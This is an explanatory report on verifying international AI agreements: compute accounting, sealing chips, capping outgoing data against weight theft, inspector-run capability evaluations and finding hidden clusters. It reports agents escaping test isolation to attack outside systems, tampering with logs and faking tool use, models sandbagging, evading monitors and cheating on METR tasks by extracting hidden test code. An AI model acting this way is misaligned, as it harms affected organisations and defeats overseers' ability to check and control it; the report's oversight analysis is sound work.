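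They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company were trying hard to evade the rules. This is their own estimate, and no company has yet undergone such an audit. An error of that size matters more when the limit is low. If the 6% is a share of all compute and all of it went to capabilities research, a company with a 20% allowance would be using 26% for that research. Under the 5% allowance in the AI Futures Project's proposal, it would be using 11%, more than twice the limit.

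The audit also relies on domestic law. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosure in documents where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53 and later in financial reports. The prospect of liability may well make a chief executive check the figures carefully. It would reassure Beijing much less, because the American government would be enforcing the law and might itself want the research to continue. The AI Futures Project recommends moving from domestic limits to international ones as soon as feasible. Inspectors would then need evidence that the company and its government could not have fabricated together, such as hashes from a tap.

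### What ran, and whether it was harmless

Even if all of this worked and inspectors could account for every chip-hour, they would know which inputs a model received and which outputs it produced, but not yet whether the work was dangerous. Recomputing an answer verifies it equally well whether the question came from a student or from a researcher designing the next model. Repeating a training step shows that the developer used the declared data, but not what the finished model can do.

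Cankaya proposes having AI systems read the sampled work inside the sealed-off computers, look for forbidden uses, and report only the hashes of suspicious material. Because the owner has to keep the records, inspectors could also search them again with better software, so a cheater would have to guess what future software might find. This would probably catch crude violations, such as a team that openly used a customer account to design training methods. Cankaya acknowledges that the purpose of a job is hard to define in a program. A request to make code run faster could come from a bank or an AI laboratory, and the text alone may not show which.

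If the agreement lets a company use its existing models for internal research, an intelligence recursion could pass every check with all its compute accounted for.

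## Containing and watching weights and clusters

Compute accounting covers only the equipment inspectors know about, as it was connected when they last saw it. Between visits, an owner could move chips to another building, run a new cable or send a model's weights elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem and deal with it mainly through seals and cameras.

### What a seal saves

The simplest seal described in the IAEA Bulletin is a pair of metal halves that lock together, with a wire to attach them. The seal preserves continuity of knowledge, so inspectors don't have to take the inventory again, which is slow and very costly. Refueling a reactor can take weeks, but cameras and radiation detectors let IAEA inspectors review recordings afterwards instead of staying on site.

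ESARDA (2021), a European association for safeguards research, interprets the safeguards agreements as giving seals and cameras only a supporting role. They detect anomalies, which the IAEA then resolves by measuring the nuclear material.

An AI inspectorate would want to know that the declared chips are still in place, that their wiring is unchanged and that no weights have left. If the monitoring record had a gap, measuring the inventory again would help much less than it does with plutonium.

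| What should stay the same | How inspectors could watch it | What they could do after a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in place | Seals, cameras, power meters | Recount the chips, but not observe what they did in the meantime |
| Wiring | Seals on links, cameras, cable checks | Check the cables, but not rule out a temporary one |
| Weights inside the site | Caps on outgoing data, control of drives | Check the original, but not rule out a copy |

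Even short gaps matter. The 100,000-chip cluster could reach the MIRI draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in seven hours.

### Keeping chips and cables in place

With eight chips to a server, the cluster has 12,500 servers. Sealing each one would take almost half as many seals as the about 27,900 that IAEA inspectors verified worldwide in 2021. Sealing whole racks and putting cameras at the doors would be cheaper.

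Repairs are a bigger difficulty. A plutonium container can stay shut for years, but if 5% of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 14 a day. The IAEA has a system for busy sites that could be adapted. It matches events the operator declares with events its instruments record, and can signal when it is safe for the operator to take an irreversible step, such as welding a fuel canister shut. At a data center, technicians could declare each repair in advance and carry it out in front of a camera. Inspectors would also need to see what happened to the old chips, since a chip reported as broken might still work and be used in another building.

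Power meters can help confirm that a sealed group of chips is idle, because any sustained load would need explaining. They are less useful when the chips are in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also uses network and processor activity has identified training with 95% accuracy in tests on ordinary workloads, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

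Wiring may be easier to control. Scher and Thiergart would also apply their limit on outside connections to groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 chips running the trillion-weight model would produce about 100 kilobytes of text a second. During training, chips exchange updates, and a full set at two bytes per weight is two terabytes. Sending that over a link sized for the text would take more than seven months.

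Inspectors could check such an arrangement without seeing any code, by examining the cables, sealing the links and watching for new ones. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Better training methods could make the bandwidth limit less effective. The April review cites research in which developers trained large models with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites. Even with that reduction, each exchange in this example would take more than two days, whereas INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites, synchronized every 38 minutes. A limit set close to what text requires would therefore still have some margin, but a looser one might not.

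### Security built into the chips

It would be simpler if the chips could report what they had done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's assessment of published work, without new tests. The paper does not rate seals, cameras or caps on a site's outgoing data separately. The table gives the ratings that matter most for containment.

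| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection; coarse power monitoring; cloud companies' usage records |
| Near-term | Chip registries; location checks by software; network limits outside the chip; commercial attestation |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; attestation that could withstand a government; off-switches |
| Speculative | Network limits built into the chip; training runs that need several governments' digital signatures |

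The measures a treaty needs most are among the least mature. For example, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them. By one estimate, secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

Many AI chips also have a protected area that can run code and hold data out of reach of the rest of the computer. A developer could use it to prove something about a job without revealing the weights. According to the review, current versions do not work for jobs spread over several chips, which rules out frontier training. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers protecting AI models from the most capable governments, notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. This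 is a problem for certification because the developer being checked has the chips in its own building and could tamper with them.

The separate security processor proposed for location checks might help. It would be sealed in with each AI chip and would monitor the chip's instructions and data. If anyone broke in, it would wipe its secrets or permanently disable the chip. Its designers expect strong physical security to take several years.

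The review argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof. A government with a specialist laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. The hardware would only need to retain evidence of an attack that inspectors could find, as an IAEA seal does. This seems a reasonable standard for counting operations, where a few altered chips would make little difference. It is less reassuring for protecting weights, since one theft is enough to compromise them. A flaw introduced at the factory would also affect every chip without leaving signs of tampering at the data center.

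For the next few years, containment would depend mostly on people, seals and cameras. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is based on the same assumption, and would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant hardware.

### Limiting what can leave

The most promising way to contain weights uses the fact that they are large. The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so at one gigabit (10^9 bits) a second it takes

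8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Simultaneous conversations the link could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | About 310,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | About 31,000 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | About 3,100 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | About 310 |

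The last column assumes that a model writes 100 tokens a second in each conversation and that a token takes up four bytes.

A cap on the data leaving a data center limits theft even if nobody knows how a thief would get in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the center's connections. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempt. They would keep the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network, housed in one building, that runs only approved software. Anything too large for the cap would have to leave on encrypted drives under physical guard.

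The cap also has to allow for smaller copies. A thief who stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen would have a somewhat worse model in a quarter of the space. And 93 days is a safe interval only if inspectors check the outgoing traffic within that time, or the owner replaces the model often enough that an old copy loses its value. If inspectors could explain 99% of the traffic, the remaining 1% would take about 25 years to carry a terabyte.

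Caps on outgoing data are hard to combine with serving customers. Running the trillion-weight model at full speed, the 100,000-chip cluster could in principle hold 200,000 conversations at once. Their text alone would need 640 megabits a second, enough to send a terabyte in three and a half hours. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about two weeks. Thiergart and colleagues state that they assume the model is much larger than the outputs that cross the boundary, and that otherwise the site needs other controls.

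Several measures would narrow the gap. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing outgoing data could allow a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that a weaker model outside write the full reply, with the most capable model only answering its short questions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. It recommends letting a message leave only in reply to an incoming one, and proposes checking the traffic against what the model should have produced, much as inspectors would when verifying workloads.

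A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research could accept a much tighter cap, because most of the model's output can stay inside. This suits the draft standard, which is meant mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research. The projects that rivals fear most may therefore be the easiest to keep from leaking. But the cap would not slow an intelligence recursion inside the laboratory or stop someone from training an imitation of the model on the answers that do get out.

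Inspectors' instruments also need limits. A camera sending out live video at one megabit a second would use a connection that could leak a terabyte in 93 days. Recordings could instead stay on site until inspectors visited. The draft standard bans wireless devices and conferencing equipment, including cameras and microphones, from areas that handle protected models. Inspectors' cameras would therefore need an exception or have to film the doors from outside.

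### A copy leaves no gap

Inspectors can detect a missing fuel rod by counting the rods in a store, but copying a file leaves the original in place. They could confirm every day that the declared weights were present and still not know whether there was a second copy.

Hashes can't show whether someone has copied the weights, because a copy has the same hash as the original. Like a seal, a hash can show whether the owner has changed the weights since inspectors tested the model, but it can't show whether the change was important.

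Seals and cameras matter more for weights than for plutonium. A seal on a spare fiber-optic socket can show that someone opened the socket. If the connection ran at a gigabit a second and was open for three hours, inspectors would know that a terabyte of data could have left. A nuclear inspector could measure the material to find out whether any was missing, but no measurement of the weights would show whether someone had copied them. The inspectorate would have to treat the model as possibly copied from then on.

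Outsiders can still learn about a nuclear site after losing continuity of knowledge there. After North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, other countries had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech. Stolen model weights produce no comparable evidence while they sit on a drive, but anyone who wants to run them needs chips, which may be easier to find.

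Security standards and certificates also guard against different people. The measures Thiergart and colleagues describe protect an owner who wants to keep its weights. An inspectorate would have to allow for an owner who might want a second copy for a secret site, and who employs the guards, holds the encryption keys and knows the building. Both sides would have to examine the device that enforces the cap, and inspectors would have to seal it. Inspectors would also need a way to control portable drives.

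Containment would have to begin before the weights existed. If a developer trained a model for a month without monitoring, seals applied later could not prove that the developer had kept only one copy. The same is true of every model trained before the verification regime began. At best, inspectors could certify that a new model's weights had stayed within monitored sites since training started.

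### When AI agents get past the controls

Most security measures assume a person is trying to get the weights out or let an attacker in. But in 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) repeatedly reached systems outside their tests.

The largest known incident happened in July while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had placed the agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got around those controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* summarizes two investigations, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages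 and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. After Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, they turned to OpenAI's own systems and continued until July 19, when monitoring flagged the activity and OpenAI began shutting down the runs.

The agents were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks, and nobody had ordered the attack. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected their systems.

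Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models under test had reached real systems without authorization. The companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in Anthropic's case, an agent published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Inspectors might have caught these mistakes with a simple check of the connections, but the OpenAI agents defeated controls that were in place.

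These incidents weaken some assumptions behind measures against human insiders, although they are not evidence that models can steal their own weights. ITWeb says that the July agents did not replicate themselves. The draft standard relies partly on background checks, interviews and a rule that two people must approve critical operations. The two-person rule works because two trusted employees are unlikely to both break the rules. Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two people, because whatever makes one copy misbehave may also affect the other. In July, more than half of the agents joined the attack, although a few refused.

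Records need protection too. Around one in five of the July agents looked into tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained faked tool use. An inspectorate that relied on logs kept inside the cluster could be misled even if the owner was honest. Recorders placed outside the cluster, on connections the models cannot control, would be safer.

Thiergart and colleagues recognize misaligned AI as a distinct insider threat and expect many defenses against governments to work against it too, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. After July, the physically simple defenses look strongest, such as having no outside cable or a hardware cap that no software inside can change. Seals on doors and racks would probably have stayed intact throughout the Hugging Face attack, because the agents used existing connections.

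If weights left a certified site, inspectors would have to work out whether the owner or a model had sent them, and the outgoing traffic might look the same in both cases.

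## Capability evaluations by inspectors

Inspectors would have to give a model tasks and score the results to find out what it can do, because seals and compute accounting do not show this. Developers and outside groups already test models this way, mostly to help a company decide whether a product is safe to release.

### What an inspection would involve

The two sides would first agree on which capabilities count as threatening. The usual candidates are doing AI research without people, breaking into computer systems, and helping someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Each needs a threshold that inspectors can test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected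 systems without a person guiding each step. Inspectors would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and what counts as well protected.

Inspectors would want a version of the model without safeguards. Developers train the models they sell to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked. Inspectors would also want the developer's most capable model, which may not be on sale. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training at least three models that it used internally and had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each already let an outside evaluator, the nonprofit METR, use their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

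The next step, called elicitation, is to get the model's best possible performance. Inspectors would write clear instructions, supply software tools, allow many attempts and perhaps train the model further on similar tasks. They would then compare its best results with the threshold.

Inspectors would confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They could record a hash of the weights before the test, then use the same weights to recompute a sample of the data center's later work. The certificate would also have to list the tools the model had during the test.

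### Levels of access

| What evaluators can use | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| The released product | A capability exists, if they manage to draw it out |
| A version without safeguards, with its written reasoning | Whether refusals were hiding an ability, and sometimes whether the model cheated or held back |
| Further training of the model (fine-tuning) | Whether a little practice brings out an ability that instructions alone did not |
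| The weights | Which model they are testing, and how it behaves on equipment they control |
| Training records and earlier versions | Whether anyone trained the model to do badly, and whether its scores fell suspiciously |
| Staff and internal messages | What the developer itself believes, and which questions the inspectors forgot to ask |

METR's access for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly of the second kind. METR (2026) lists the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and answered a questionnaire about risks. METR sent its tasks to the models over a network connection.

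With this arrangement, the developer's computers produce every answer. A company that volunteered for a test would have little reason to tamper with the answers, but a developer trying to avoid sabotage might pass the inspectors' questions to a weaker model. Inspectors could prevent this by running the test themselves on weights whose hash they had recorded, using the kind of sealed-off computers proposed for checking workloads.

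Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show. In the 2024 study *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, researchers trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the ability fully, and training on one locked skill could unlock others. An inspectorate could use the same method if it suspected that a model had hidden abilities. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had installed the locks themselves in fairly small models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning would defeat a government's best attempt to hide an ability.

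### Why failure proves less than success

If a model breaks into a realistic, well-defended test network, inspectors know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Its developer may also have trained it to fail, or it may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The possibility of deliberate failure greatly reduces what inspectors can learn from a poor score. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a project's model could do AI research without people, and that a good test would reveal this ability 90% of the time. If the model fails the test, the chance falls to

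(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If a model with the ability has an even chance of hiding it successfully, the test would reveal the ability only 45% of the time. If the model failed the test, the chance that it has the ability would fall to about 12%. Better test questions would not help much, since most of the remaining doubt is about whether the model tried.

Even when the model does try, inspectors can miss tasks at which it rarely succeeds. As with sampled workloads, 300 attempts would probably reveal a success rate of 1% but would usually miss one of 0.1%. The 100,000-chip cluster's unexplained capacity could run 12,000 copies of the model. If each copy made one attempt at the 0.1% rate, about 12 would succeed. That would be enough for a hacker, who can usually tell which attempt worked. In research, the 12 good results may be harder to identify.

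Test tasks also differ from real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to many agents working together. An intelligence recursion would involve many agents working together.

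### Models that recognize a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made covert misbehavior less likely, so a model that detected the test would look better behaved than it was. The study measured behavior rather than ability, but a model that detects a test also has the information it would need to hide an ability.

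A measurement like this depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and newer models seem better at leaving things out. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

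OpenAI also gives reasons to be less worried. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring.

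That last point is reassuring for a company checking whether its model will misbehave without being told to, but much less so for a rival's inspectors, because an owner who wanted a certificate could give the model the same instruction.

New designs may add to the difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model produces any text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

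### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR usually measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day. Longer tasks are generally harder for models, so METR can estimate the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results.

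Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Its score depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
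|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a certificate required a time horizon below 40 hours. Sol would qualify under METR's standard method, although the top of the confidence interval is right at the limit. It would fail under either of the other two methods. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

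METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave no sign that Sol was far ahead of other models. This approach is sensible for a cooperative reviewer, but a rival would be less willing to rely on scores supplied by the developer it suspected.

Owners seeking a certificate would also have a reason to prefer the standard scoring method, since it would give a low score to a model that cheated on the hardest tasks. Inspectors would do better to close the loophole and repeat the task. They should also count the cheating as evidence of capability, because extracting hidden code from a test environment takes some skill at hacking.

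METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. It said that without deep access to the company's internal systems, tests before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding misbehavior.

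### Turning a failure into a bound

To conclude that a model's ability lies below a limit, inspectors need reasons to think that they got close to its best performance, and a wide margin helps. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. METR also knew of no change to the model's architecture, training incentives or available tools that would have affected its judgment of the risk. Together, these findings gave much better grounds for calling the model low-risk than the score alone.

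Training records could support a bound in a similar way. A developer tests its model repeatedly during training, and scores normally rise. If the scores fell shortly before an inspection, inspectors would treat this as an anomaly and test the version from before the drop.

A developer's everyday use of its model may be the most useful evidence, because a developer that wants good research from a model has to let it perform well. Over 11 weeks in 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It looked at internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October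 2026, to AI.

METR also used weaker evidence from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

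Deeper access also changed what outsiders learned about a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which METR could read, as saying it was plausible that the company did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

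A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves it uncertain whether the true factor is above or below two. If a certificate depended on the answer, measurement error would affect whether it was granted, just as it can affect whether the alarm sounds at a large plutonium plant. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by setting the limit well below the level that both sides considered dangerous, but it would then deny certificates to more harmless projects.

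### Who evaluates models now

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do much of the public testing. They examine some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. METR and similar groups also work by invitation. METR lists several recent projects that went beyond questioning a model. In October 2026, for example, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research described spending three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found new weaknesses.

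On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what the evaluators should see or how they should report.

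In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists what remained off limits, including customer data and model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators had less access.

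The exclusion of architecture could weaken a certificate, because an inspector who could not examine the architecture would have less basis for ruling out a hidden ability. METR used the absence of important architectural changes to support its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and some experts fear that architectural changes will make reasoning unreadable.

OpenAI began its own program on November 16 with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. They will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlines a six-week pilot in which Transluce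 staff will review how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

This work mostly concerns whether models behave as intended and whether monitors would detect it if they did not. It could help inspectors judge whether a low score reflects a model's actual abilities, but it would not by itself show that those abilities are below a limit.

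Several researchers objected that the program gave less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments existed and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge, which seems correct based on the published terms.

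China lists its own concerns in its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued the previous version in September 2025, and it already covered loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These concerns overlap with the thresholds that American companies use, so the two countries might agree fairly easily on what to test for, though agreeing on the tests and the passing scores would be harder. The framework is domestic guidance, so it gives foreign inspectors no right to examine a Chinese model. The Chinese government likewise has no right to inspect models under the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

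### When the inspectors come from a rival

An invited evaluator depends on the company's cooperation and can usually assume good faith. For the Sol evaluation, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A rival's inspectors would need the right to reach an unwelcome conclusion and report it to their own government.

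Inspectors would also need to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers who trust METR can still learn something from its conclusions. Beijing, however, would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's account of evidence that no Chinese official had seen, but showing officials the evidence would expose the developer's secrets.

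The closest thing to an inspection between rivals took place between two companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that they tested each other's models in 2025. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other's tests would work, and both published the results, including criticism. But the companies had already released the models, and neither's conclusions could lead to an attack on the other. Governments can also test a rival's model without permission if its weights are public, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But developers are unlikely to publish the weights of the models that rivals fear most.

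Inspectors and owners would also dispute which tests to use. Inspectors would want to keep some tests private, like those in the AI Futures Project's proposed index, so that an owner could not train its model to fail them. But a private test of weapons knowledge would show the owner what the inspectors' government knew, and an owner might suspect its rivals of choosing tasks that made any strong model look dangerous. As a compromise, each side could contribute sealed questions and both could watch the scoring.

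The owner would also have a stronger reason than any company METR has tested to make its model look weak. A company with a worrying result can add safeguards, delay a release or dispute the finding in public, but an owner that failed a rival's test could lose its protection from sabotage.

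## Finding projects that were never declared

A state that expected one of its models to fail an inspection could leave the whole project out of its declaration. Inspectors would then have no model to test and no racks to seal. In nuclear safeguards, governments adopted the Additional Protocol to help inspectors judge whether a state's declaration is complete, with nothing relevant left out.

Better inspection of declared sites cannot make up for a weak search elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating state will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden data centers, a state that knew this and wanted to cheat would build a hidden data center. The more a rival suspects the state is hiding, the less a project certificate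 will therefore reassure it.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. They consider only large-scale AI, which they define as work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data on the chip | Early versions exist | Exploit a design flaw or tamper with the chip |
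| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Mostly designs | Route data around the taps |
| Power and other sensors | Physical effects of computing | Analysis unsolved | Stay within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | What staff choose to report | Ready with little preparation | Use a few loyal, closely watched people |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Ready with little preparation | Choose people who lie well |
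| National intelligence | Human sources, communications, computer networks | In use already | Counterintelligence |

Taps and sensors work only on equipment that inspectors can reach, so they cannot find a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to fill this gap. Inspectors could track chips from factory to destruction, checking random samples along the way. Or manufacturers could lock chips or servers so that they slow down without regular digital permission from the inspectorate, which would soon make a hidden cluster useless.

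Locks would do little about chips already in use, since replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Locks also have to withstand a government's engineers, and Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. An inspectorate that could switch off a country's chips could use that power against the country, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

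In 2025 they concluded that only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could offer some assurance soon. They call the effectiveness of all three of these personnel-based layers unclear, so the methods that are ready first are hard to rely on. They expected states to be able to get around the technical layers until research and testing had advanced a great deal. They think states could eventually have all six layers, because they found a plausible answer to every evasion they identified. This is encouraging, but a government would look for evasions they had not identified.

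### The physical signs of a large cluster

The earliest sign of an undeclared project is the purchase of chips. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Koopmanschap and Barten think that after a thorough search of such records, about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would still be unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could hide. The limit rules out very little, since a million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000.

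A large cluster also needs a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Other estimates run from 100 to 150, depending on how much surrounding equipment they include, and newer chips could push the total to 200. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve factories with comparable demand, such as aluminum smelters. But a large, steady load is not proof of AI, because some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 megawatts. A state could also avoid the grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

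Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and the owner needs cooling equipment to remove it. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but it may have a row of cooling towers outside. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the towers can be a clue that a building houses a cluster, though this clue disappears as clusters get smaller.

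| H100s or equivalent | Power | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large cooling plant | A major industrial site |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A data center, to a trained eye |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital or hotel |
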